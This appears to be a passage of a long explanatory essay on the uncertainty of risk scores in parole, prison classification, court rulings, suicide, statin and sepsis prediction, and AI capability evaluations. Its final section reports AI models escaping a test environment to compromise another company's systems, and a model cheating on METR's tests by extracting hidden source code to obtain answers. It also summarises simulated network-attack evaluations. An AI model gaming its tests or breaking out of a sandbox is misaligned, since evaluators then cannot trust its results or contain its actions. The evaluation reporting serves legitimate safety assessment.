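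Under the old rules, hearings did change decisions. Alonzo Allen had the same TIGER rating as Alexander and a similar criminal history. In 2021 a warden told the board how hard Allen had worked in prison, and a board member asked whether the score might be wrong. The board voted unanimously to release him, and nearly four years later he was working full time as a truck driver and hadn't violated his parole. His success doesn't show that the rating was wrong, since many people at moderate risk never reoffend. Under the new rule, though, the board would not hear evidence like the warden's.

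Parole has since become rare in Louisiana. The board released 858 people in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024, and 185 in his first two years, a fall of 78%. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and the share that ended in parole fell from about 48% to 26%. If that share had stayed at 48%, the board would have released about 343 people, so the drop in hearings accounts for roughly three-quarters of the decline in releases.

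It is unclear how much of that drop is due to TIGER. The board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores between August and mid-December 2024, but the same law also raised the required time without a major disciplinary offence from one year to three. The board's director also says that a temporary surge in parole caused by a 2017 reform had already ended. *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) cites a forecast that the cuts to parole will double the prison population by 2034. Much of that growth would presumably come from a companion law that abolished parole for nearly everyone whose crime took place after 1 August 2024, whatever their score.

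The rule for older prisoners may also be unconstitutional. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, points out that the US Constitution forbids states from increasing the sentence for a crime after it was committed, and that courts have traditionally treated the chance of parole as part of the sentence.

### Michigan's housing pilot

Michigan plans to use a risk score to set prisoners' security levels, a less drastic decision than detention, sentence or parole. Mathews (2026), in *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*, reports that the state's corrections department will begin a pilot in selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026. The system, which the department developed with the nonprofit Recidiviz, will predict violence in order to place prisoners at one of four levels (I, II, IV and V). The level affects how freely a prisoner can move and how closely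 staff watch him. At lower levels he may also have more access to vocational training and higher education.

A mistake in classifying a prisoner is less harmful than a mistake about parole, and easier to correct. The department plans to update its classifications continually with new data, so a prisoner's recent behaviour should be able to change his level. It also says it will test the tool's performance before using it more widely. But bzh.life's *У в'язницях США штучний інтелект прогнозуватиме, наскільки небезпечними можуть бути ув'язнені*, a Ukrainian news report, notes that the department hasn't said whether the system will make the decisions or only advise staff.

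The department expects the new system to predict violence about 30% more accurately. It hasn't explained how it calculated this, and nobody can check the figure without knowing the measure and the starting point. Suppose the current system has an AUC of 0.65. The claim could then mean any of these:

- The AUC itself is 30% higher, at about 0.85. This would be far above the usual results for risk instruments.
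- The improvement over random guessing is 30% larger, which gives an AUC of about 0.70.
- The gap between the system and perfect ranking is 30% smaller, which gives an AUC of about 0.76.

It could also refer to something other than AUC, such as the share of violent prisoners placed at the highest level. *Мичиган запускает ИИ-алгоритм для сортировки заключённых по уровню опасности* (2026), a Russian news report, also reports that the tool has not been independently validated. Some caution is reasonable because neither of the two studies that tested the VRAG-R on violence inside a hospital found that it worked.

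The pilot won't necessarily show whether the new system works better than the old one. Staff watch prisoners at the highest level closely, which prevents some violence, so a model trained on prison records may underestimate the risk these prisoners pose. The department has also added 870 high-security beds since January, which could explain any fall in violence. A fair test would choose the pilot prisons at random and compare them with similar prisons that keep the old system.

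### How courts have treated error

The US Supreme Court has accepted predictions of violence despite a warning that most were wrong. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), a Texas jury could sentence Thomas Barefoot to death for murder only if it found that he would be a continuing threat. Two psychiatrists who had never examined him testified that he would be, and one claimed to be absolutely certain. The American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that such predictions were wrong two times out of three. The majority allowed the testimony, reasoning that psychiatrists were not always wrong and that cross-examination and opposing experts could expose weak predictions.

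In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Court had already required "clear and convincing" evidence to commit someone to a psychiatric hospital against his will, a standard between "more likely than not" and "beyond a reasonable doubt". It rejected the stricter standard partly because, given the uncertainty of psychiatry, it doubted that a state could ever prove dangerousness beyond a reasonable doubt. Federal law uses the same "clear and convincing" standard for holding a dangerous defendant before trial, and the Court upheld that law in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). Some states, however, require proof beyond a reasonable doubt before confining someone as a sexually violent predator.

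These standards set how sure the court must be, and a statute must separately set how high the risk has to be. Several of the predator laws require that a new offence be more likely than not. No score in Static-99R's routine five-year table corresponds to a risk of 50% or more, so the state usually has to rely on a longer period or on evidence beyond the score.

Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), federal judges deciding whether to admit expert testimony based on a scientific technique should consider, among other factors, its known or potential error rate. But a risk score has several error rates, and an expert could truthfully quote any of them. Among white defendants in Broward County, COMPAS misclassified 33% of people overall, flagged 23% of those who did not reoffend, and missed 48% of those who did, while 41% of its flags were wrong. The federal rules of evidence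 also don't generally apply to bail or sentencing, where judges often see such scores, and parole boards aren't courts.

The leading American case on risk scores at sentencing is *State v. Loomis* (2016). A Wisconsin judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing COMPAS scores that put him at high risk. Loomis objected that he couldn't examine the formula, which Northpointe kept secret, and that the score described groups. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had other reasons for it. But it ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that reports containing COMPAS scores must carry a written warning about the secrecy of the formula, its reliance on group data, the lack of a validation study in Wisconsin and the concerns about race. The warning alerts judges that a score may be wrong, but it doesn't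 include how often scores are wrong or in which direction.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Canada's supreme court held that the prison service had broken its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information accurate. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, had argued that nobody had shown that five instruments the service used, including the VRAG, Static-99 and the Psychopathy Checklist, were valid for Indigenous people. The court ruled against the service because it had known of this concern for years and kept using the instruments without investigating. The court didn't find that the scores were wrong for Indigenous prisoners, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. The ruling makes the prison service responsible for checking the instruments, and the service has the records and money to do it.

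### Measurement error at a fixed cutoff

The most detailed judicial discussion of measurement error at a cutoff concerns IQ scores, which measure a present ability, whereas risk scores predict an event. *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002) barred American states from executing people with intellectual disability. Many states define that disability partly as an IQ of 70 or below, so a few points of measurement error can determine whether a person may be executed.

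A margin of error for one person also makes more sense for IQ than for reoffending, because a psychologist can test the same man several times. His "true" score is the average he would get over many tests.

In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the prisoner had seven valid IQ scores between 71 and 80. Because none was 70 or lower, Florida refused to consider any other evidence of disability. The Supreme Court rejected that rule because the state treated an imprecise score as final. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause’s Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026), a prisoner whose score is 75 or below after accounting for error must be able to present evidence about how he copes with daily life. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the Court added that judges may not dismiss the lower part of a score's range because, for example, the prisoner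 was depressed when he took the test.

Neither case settled what courts should do when a person has several scores. Joseph Smith, on death row in Alabama, had scores of 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. A federal court said the case was close, considered his difficulties with daily life, and found him intellectually disabled. In *Hamm, Commissioner, Alabama Department of Corrections v. Smith* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to decide how courts may consider the combined effect of several scores, but it dismissed the case on 21 May without answering the question, which left the ruling for Smith in place.

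Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, thought the dismissal was right. Alabama had never asked the trial court to combine the scores by any particular method, and no expert on either side had done so. The parties agreed that the Constitution doesn't prescribe a formula. She also defended the trial court's "holistic" approach, in which the judge considers each score with its margin of error alongside expert opinion and other evidence. In her view, clinicians make the diagnosis this way because someone with a score above 70 may function as poorly as someone with a lower one.

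Justice Alito wrote the main dissent. Justice Thomas joined all of it, and Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Gorsuch joined most of it. (Thomas also wrote separately that the Court should overrule *Atkins*.) Alito argued that without clear rules, these cases would become "battles of experts". He described three acceptable methods of assessing multiple IQ scores: a composite score, the median, and an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster. Under his approach, a court that used one of these methods and found an IQ above 70 could reject the claim on that basis alone.

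The choice of method matters in Smith's case. The figures below assume that every test had a standard error of measurement of 3 points, as his score of 72 did.

| Method | Estimate of Smith's IQ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score minus one standard error | 69 | – |
| Median | 74 | – |
| Average | 74.6 | 72.0–77.2 |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.9 | 73.5 | 70.8–76.3 |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.8 | 72.3 | 69.4–75.2 |
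| Highest score | 78 | – |

A composite is lower than the average because doing badly on five tests is rarer than doing badly on one. If $\bar x$ is the average of $k$ scores and $r$ is the correlation between the tests, the composite is

$$100 + \frac{\bar x - 100}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1+(k-1)r}{k}}}$$

Alito would let a court reject a claim if the composite's whole interval is above 70. Smith's interval is entirely above 70 if the correlation is 0.9, but not if it is 0.8. The intervals also assume that errors on different tests are independent, so they would be too narrow if the same fault affected several tests.

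Alito was right to object to the first method in the table, which he called "flagrantly unsound" and accused the appeals court of using in an earlier ruling. Suppose a man's true IQ is 76. His score on one test, minus one standard error, has a 16% chance of being 70 or below. Over five tests, the chance of this happening at least once rises to 58%, so the rule favours whoever has taken the most tests. Relying on the highest score, which Alabama suggested as one option, has the opposite fault. A man with a true IQ of 68 would have about a 77% chance of scoring above 70 at least once in five tests.

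The justices also disagreed about which scores deserve more trust. Alito cited psychologists who trust the higher scores more, because anxiety, tiredness or deliberate failure can lower a score but little can raise it. Sotomayor cited a professional association's view that when all of a person's scores are far below 100, the true score may be even lower. The composite calculation gives some support to the view Sotomayor cited, but it doesn't rule out that anxiety or tiredness lowered a score.

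On the scores alone, Smith's IQ is probably above 70 by any sensible method, and he had the burden of proof. The disagreement is about whether other evidence can outweigh the scores. Alito thought the trial court had used Smith's trouble with shopping and bank accounts to lower its estimate of his IQ, which *Moore* forbids. Sotomayor thought the court had properly used that evidence to judge his intellectual functioning as a whole.

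*Hall* is a death penalty case and doesn't bind parole boards, but its reasoning about cutoffs is a sensible model for them, because a result near the cutoff becomes a reason to hear more evidence. In Louisiana, a prisoner whose score is just above the "low" range loses the hearing where he could have presented that evidence.

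## When should a clinician act on a risk score?

Louisiana denies parole hearings to prisoners whose risk scores are too high, and clinicians may withhold treatment from hospital patients whose scores are too low. English guidelines tell clinicians not to use scores to predict suicide, but to use one when deciding whether to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. The better suicide scores rank people by risk about as well as heart scores do, so the advice must differ mostly because of what clinicians do with the result.

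### Machine-learning predictions of suicide

Checklists for rating suicide risk have a poor record, and researchers hoped machine learning would do better. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies with 35 million records, including 249,000 suicides or episodes of self-harm.

| Outcome | Study design | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
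|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm | Cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Either | Cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 9% |
| Self-harm | Case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |

Case-control studies tend to exaggerate a score's accuracy because researchers pick people who have already harmed themselves and compare them with others who haven't. A cohort study covers everyone in some group, as a hospital would have to, so the first three rows are a better guide to how accurate a score would be in practice.

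Suppose a hospital applies the suicide algorithm to 10,000 patients, 70 of whom will die by suicide within a year. The algorithm flags about 32 of the 70 and about 500 other patients. A flag raises a patient's estimated risk from 0.7% to 6%. Not being flagged lowers it only to 0.4%, and about 38 of the 70 deaths are among unflagged patients.

(The review also gives negative predictive values of 90% and 96% for self-harm. These must be mistakes, because at its base rate of 2.1%, clearing everybody would be right 97.9% of the time.)

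The yearly figures also make the algorithms look more useful than they are to a clinician discharging a patient tonight, who is mostly worried about the next few days or weeks. About 6.5% of psychiatric inpatients harm themselves in the year after discharge, but only 2.1% do so in the first four weeks. Even if an algorithm were 20 times as likely to flag a patient who will self-harm as one who won't, about twice the ratio in these studies, only 30% of the patients it flagged would harm themselves within four weeks.

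Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate to use for screening patients or deciding who gets intensive treatment. They argue that with a high cutoff, most of an expensive service goes to people who may not need it, while most of the people who will die don't get it.

That argument compares the algorithm with perfect foresight. In one study they cite, the 5% of patients with the highest scores accounted for 48% of the suicides over the next 90 days. If a clinic has places for only 5% of its patients, choosing at random would reach about 5% of those who will die, and using the score would reach nearly ten times as many. The clinic needs to know whether the score does better than the way it chooses patients now.

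The low sensitivities also depend partly on the choice of cutoff. When a study reported several cutoffs, Spittal and colleagues used the one that flagged the top 5% of patients. The evidence is also weak, since they rated only three of the 53 studies at low risk of bias.

### Why NICE rejects risk tools for self-harm

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes clinical guidelines for England. Its 2022 guideline on self-harm tells clinicians not to use risk tools, or categories such as low, medium and high, to predict suicide or further self-harm. It also tells them not to use these tools or categories to decide who gets treatment or who can go home.

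NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) found no study that compared patients assessed with a risk assessment tool and patients assessed without one. The only two studies it included compared ratings by different professionals, such as nurses and psychiatrists, and found that neither group was clearly better at identifying who would self-harm again.

The committee therefore relied mainly on its own experience. Its members knew of treatments that services offered only to "high risk" patients, and they worried that a fixed label would stop staff noticing when someone's situation changed. They accepted that a tool might help guide an assessment, but thought the harms outweighed this benefit.

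NICE recommends that a mental health professional carry out a psychosocial assessment of every patient as soon as possible after an episode of self-harm. The professional asks why it happened, what the person needs, and what might make another episode more or less likely. The answers go into a "formulation", a short account of the person's difficulties and strengths that guides the care plan. NICE also recommends offering adults a structured psychological therapy, usually of four to ten sessions, whatever their risk.

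NHS England's guidance *Staying safe from suicide* gives the example of Jamil, who attempted suicide after his business failed. He is more likely to act on suicidal impulses when he drinks, has migraines or feels he is a burden. His brother, exercise and hopes for a new business help keep him safe. A clinician can influence most of these factors, whereas many risk scores rely heavily on age, sex and past self-harm, which a clinician cannot change.

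Even with a formulation, somebody still has to make a prediction when deciding whether Jamil can safely go home tonight. NHS England advises staff to tell colleagues, for example, that they are "very concerned" about a person's safety today, which is a judgement of risk without a number.

NHS England's 2025 guidance extended NICE's advice to all mental health practitioners. NHS England points out that four in five people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services were rated as low or no risk at their last contact. It takes this "low-risk paradox" as proof that prediction tools don't work.

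The figure doesn't prove that. Suppose clinicians rate 95% of patients as low or no risk, and 80% of the suicides occur among them. The other 5% of patients account for 20% of the deaths, so their risk is nearly five times that of the lower-rated patients, and the ratings are informative. Most deaths occur in the low-risk group because it contains most of the patients. But the figure is a very good reason not to refuse someone care because of a low rating. One bereaved parent who advised on the guidance said that staff had asked their son three crude questions and rated him low-risk the day before he took his own life.

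### The case for percentages

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, object that NICE drew firm conclusions from almost no evidence. They agree that denial of care is a serious concern. But clinicians without a tool can also turn patients away, and nobody has tested whether tools make this more common. They also criticise the committee for deciding that further research was unnecessary. (Fazel, who led the 2012 meta-analysis of violence instruments, also helped develop the suicide tool that the two discuss.)

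That tool is OxSATS, an online calculator for people who have harmed themselves. It combines 11 facts, including age, sex and history of self-harm, into a percentage risk of suicide within six or twelve months. Fazel, Vazquez-Montes and colleagues built it from the records of 53,172 people in Sweden (*Risk of death by suicide following self-harm presentations to healthcare*, 2023).

*Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2024) argues for reporting risk as a percentage rather than a category. Categories treat everyone in the same group alike and separate people whose risks are just above and just below a cutoff. A percentage also lets the clinician use a different threshold for each decision. For example, a patient with strong support at home might need a higher risk to justify admission than someone who lives alone.

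This answers the objection to labels, but the clinician still has to decide whether to act. With a cutoff of 1%, OxSATS had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 54% in Swedish patients whose data the developers had set aside for testing, so it flagged nearly half of them. About 2% of the flagged patients died by suicide within a year, compared with about 0.4% of the rest.

The predicted percentages also have to be accurate. Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026) tested OxSATS on 16,130 people who had come to an Oxford hospital after self-harm (*External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model*). It ranked them fairly well, with a concordance index (a version of the AUC that accounts for timing) of 0.73. But it predicted about 186 deaths, and only 106 people died. The researchers then used the same patients to adjust the formula so that the totals matched.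 The adjusted version therefore needs testing elsewhere, and they warn that the original cutoffs no longer apply to it.

Clinicians' own judgment may be worse than a risk score. Lagerberg and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' predictions of suicide had an AUC of 0.57, though the interval of 0.36 to 0.73 is too wide to show much. But the University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used* describes research in which most scales for self-harm did no better than ratings by clinicians or patients, and some did considerably worse.

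Seyedsalehi and Fazel's strongest evidence is a study of American primary care, which found that a safety plan with follow-up calls would be cost-effective even if only 0.07% of the people flagged would otherwise die by suicide. For cognitive behavioural therapy, the threshold was 0.2%. A positive predictive value of 6% is well above both.

However, these figures weaken the case for scoring patients who have already harmed themselves. About 0.7% of the Oxford patients died within a year, and even the Swedish patients below the OxSATS cutoff had a risk of about 0.4%. If similar limits apply in hospitals, the whole group is above them, so everyone should get the offer. That is NICE's policy, although for different reasons. A score would be more useful in general practice, where the average risk is far lower and most patients are below the limits.

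Nobody yet knows whether using a prediction tool saves lives. In 2026 Seyedsalehi and Fazel described a randomised trial, then under way in American mental health clinics, to compare suicide attempts with and without a prediction model. They oppose using such tools in routine care before researchers have validated them and studied their effects.

### The ten-year threshold for statins

In cardiovascular prevention, doctors decide what to offer using a score that estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. A 2018 American guideline, replaced in 2026, told doctors to calculate this risk with the "pooled cohort equations" and generally to recommend a statin at 7.5% or more. NICE's 2023 guideline uses a British score, QRISK3, and tells doctors to offer a statin at 10% or more.

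Trials suggest that statins prevent roughly a quarter of heart attacks and strokes, though the share depends on how much they lower a person's cholesterol. If we assume a quarter, the benefit at different levels of risk is as follows.

| Ten-year risk | Events per 1,000 people without statins | Events that statins prevent | People treated per event prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | about 12 | 80 |
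| 7.5% | 75 | about 19 | 53 |
| 10% | 100 | 25 | 40 |
| 20% | 200 | 50 | 20 |

At NICE's threshold, 39 of every 40 people take a tablet every day for ten years without avoiding a heart attack or stroke.

According to *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, the American pooled equations overestimated risk in recent patients by 40% to 80%. A person with an estimate of 7.5% therefore had a real risk of perhaps 4% to 5%. In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced the PREVENT equations, based on more than three million adults. They cover ages 30 to 79 instead of 40 to 75 and no longer include race.

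*Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* reports that the average ten-year risk among 50,123 patients at Vanderbilt University's primary care clinics was 7.5% by the old equations and 3.6% by PREVENT. Among the 36,430 who weren't taking statins, the number eligible fell by 78% with PREVENT. James Diao and colleagues projected in 2024 that 14.3 million fewer American adults would take statins or qualify for them if clinicians switched to PREVENT and kept the same thresholds.

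Patients' health had not changed, so the drop raises the question of whether the threshold should fall too. If doctors were right to treat people at a *real* risk of 7.5%, the old equations led them to treat too many, but if they were satisfied with the group they were treating, the cutoff for PREVENT should be lower. Doctors can't simply reuse a threshold chosen for one set of equations with another, as Lagerberg and colleagues found with OxSATS.

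PREVENT's estimates may also be too low for people deciding whether to start a statin. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* compares the predictions of both sets of equations with outcomes in a large group of American patients. Among those who didn't take statins, PREVENT underestimated the risk, while the old equations were close except for the highest-risk tenth. A likely reason for the underestimate is that many people in modern data take statins, which prevent some of their heart attacks. The threshold formula uses the risk without treatment, so a woman deciding whether to start a statin needs to know her risk without one. But people who don't take statins may also differ in other ways from those who do, so this comparison doesn't settle which equations are better for her.

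### Offers, refusals and low scores

A person at NICE's threshold has a 10% chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. In the cohort studies that Spittal and colleagues combined, 17% of the people flagged for self-harm later harmed themselves. If positive predictive value were the only criterion, the self-harm flag would be a better reason to act than a heart score at the threshold.

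A needless statin does little harm because the tablets are cheap, serious side effects are rare, and a patient who feels unwell can stop taking them. By the threshold formula, a clinician who prescribes at a 10% risk is treating a missed case as nine times as bad as needless treatment. That seems reasonable when a missed case may lead to a stroke and needless treatment means taking a daily tablet.

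A patient who hates taking tablets can also decline a statin at a score of 12%, so the guideline's 10% threshold doesn't have to suit everyone. NICE tells doctors not to rule out a statin just because the score is below the threshold if the patient wants one after hearing the pros and cons, or if the score may understate her risk.

Admitting someone to a psychiatric hospital against his will is very different. Suppose an algorithm gives him a 6% risk of suicide within a year. Only part of that risk falls within a stay of a few weeks, and the hospital may not be able to prevent all of it. The case for admission is therefore weaker than the formula might suggest, even though a death is much worse than a few weeks in hospital. He also can't refuse, and he can't get the time back if the admission was unnecessary. NHS England says that fear of admission often stops people from disclosing suicidal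 feelings. A tool that leads to detention could therefore make patients' answers less honest, whereas a cholesterol test doesn't depend on what the patient fears the doctor will do.

A low score is also less dangerous for heart disease than for suicide risk. Heart disease usually develops over years, so a doctor can repeat the calculation later. Suicidal impulses can change within minutes, and a patient who goes home without help because of a low score may not be assessed again.

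Some treatments help but are in short supply, and they fall between a phone call, which everyone should get, and detention, which no score can justify by itself. A clinic with 20 places for intensive therapy and 200 patients has to decide who goes first. A calibrated score could reasonably help set the order, as long as everyone still gets an assessment and basic aftercare and the score works better than the clinic's present method. NICE's rule forbids this use too. NICE's evidence is too thin to show that it would be harmful, though the lack of trials means nobody can show that it would help.

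### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals sometimes adopt a risk score before anyone outside the company that made it has checked it. Epic, an American medical records software company, built a model that repeatedly scores hospital patients and alerts staff to those who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating sepsis early with antibiotics and fluids saves lives.

Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* puts the average AUC in independent studies, covering 922,754 cases, at 0.65 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.70). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC in individual studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic's range didn't indicate how low the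 AUC could fall, since results from three sites can't show how much a model's performance will vary across hundreds of hospitals.

Andrew Wong and colleagues reported in 2021 that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis at the University of Michigan, although it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis.

Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) covers 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems, where the AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The results are much better, but still varied considerably between institutions. The model produced a great many alerts, most of which were still false. The researchers recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts.

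A hospital that tests a sepsis risk score has to decide which scores to count. Many studies take each patient's highest score during the whole stay and check whether that patient had sepsis. But staff can't know at the time which score will be the highest, and a patient who stays longer has more chances to set off a false alarm. The highest score may also come after a doctor has already recognised the infection and started antibiotics, when an alert no longer helps. A better test would count only the alerts that arrive early enough to change treatment.

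When an alert fires, a nurse or doctor normally has to look at the patient, which takes little time for one false alarm. Thousands of false alarms take staff away from other patients and lead them to ignore later alerts. Staff could also make the opposite mistake and assume a patient is fine because the model gave no alert. If a nurse thinks a patient has sepsis, a low score is no reason to delay the antibiotics.

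## How uncertain are scores for dangerous AI capabilities?

Testers can't check scores for dangerous AI capabilities against real outcomes, because no AI system has yet caused the kind of catastrophe the tests are supposed to warn about. A hospital can check a sepsis model by comparing its alerts with the patients who went on to develop sepsis. Unlike hospitals and parole boards, though, testers can give the same model the same task as often as they like.

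### What the scores measure

The simplest score is a success rate on a hazardous task, such as breaking into a practice computer network. Testers also estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate (usually 50%). Uplift is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with the tools they already have, such as a search engine.

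None of these is a probability of harm. A VRAG total can be converted into a percentage because researchers recorded what 618 men went on to do, but no such table exists for AI models with a time horizon of 16 hours. Serious incidents have happened, but too few to calibrate a score. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment in 2026 and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. Even if 50 earlier models had caused no catastrophes, the data would be compatible with a true rate of almost 6% per model, and those models were weaker than the ones that now need assessing.

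Repeated testing separates luck from differences in individual risk, which Imrey and Dawid thought could not be done for offenders. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, normally runs each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had been a coin flip, only about 3% of them would have had six identical results. So most of the uncertainty about whether GPT-5 will complete a task of this length comes from not knowing which task it will be.

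This means that running the same tasks again adds little information. If $m$ is the number of runs per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same task, the standard correction divides the total number of runs by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If we assume GPT-5 had a 50% chance of succeeding at each of the mixed tasks, the correlation between runs of the same task, $\rho$, is about 0.67. Six runs of one task then give about as much information as 1.4 runs of different tasks, and even a million would give no more than 1.5 such runs would. METR needs more tasks to estimate performance on new tasks more precisely.

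### Ten attempts at a network attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for a later version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The intervals below use Wilson's formula.

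| Model | Attacks completed | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |

Ten attempts are too few to show that the later version is better at this attack. If the two versions had the same success rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. AISI has other evidence that the later version is stronger. That version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the early version never completed it.

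Counting steps gives more information than counting completed attacks. The early Mythos version completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Opus 4.6 would score zero if only completed attacks counted, the same as a model that couldn't complete the first step.

The wide intervals matter less if an attacker can keep trying. At a success rate of 30%, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 97%. At the bottom of the interval, 11%, the chance is still about 68%. But real attempts may not be independent, because a company that notices one break-in can strengthen its defences before the next.

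### Estimating a time horizon

METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying skilled people to do it. It then fits a logistic curve to the model's results. If $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon and $p$ is its chance of success,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)$$

where $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the right-hand side is zero and $p$ is 50%. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours. The model would then have an 80% chance of completing a 3-hour task, but a 99% chance only on tasks of about 7 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

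The intervals for recent models are wide. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR put the early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. AISI calculates that METR's 80% horizons have recently doubled about every four months. At that rate, the interval for Opus 4.6 covers roughly 15 months of progress.

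Cotra, who works at METR, says this is because the suite has few very long tasks, the times humans need for them are more often guesses than measurements, and the best models pass so much of the suite that their scores on it don't separate them. Only five of the 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, a technology news site, and METR calls any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. AISI has the same problem with its own shorter cyber tasks. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks lasting eight hours or more on every run, which gives only a lower limit on its ability.

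Comparisons between models' time horizons are more reliable than the horizons themselves. If METR's guesses of how long humans take are double the true time for every long task, the horizons of all the leading models are too long by about the same factor, and their ranking hardly changes.

METR has since added harder tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some would take people far longer than the old ones, and others are more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported new tests of public models in November, and wrote in their full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

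### Cheating on the test

Even with longer tasks, evaluators still have to decide what counts as a success. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

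| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

More runs would narrow the interval in each row, but we still wouldn't know which row to use. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the runs with cheating leaves no data on several of the long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

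METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That is reasonable, but it means the conclusion rests mainly on evidence from outside METR's own test. (OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions.)

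The best way to score stolen answers also depends on the danger being assessed. Someone who wants to know whether a model can do a week of honest engineering should not count them, but someone worried about hacking should take them seriously, since finding and extracting hidden code is a hacking skill.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. If they do it badly, the score is too low, and repeating the test the same way will make the score more precise but still too low.

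Models read and write text in small chunks called tokens, so a limit on tokens restricts how much work a model can do. AISI's results show how much such a limit can affect scores. In the network attack, AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit. For its shorter cyber tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million so that it can compare new models with old ones, and it acknowledges that this understates what the new ones can do. GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks under that limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt without the limit.

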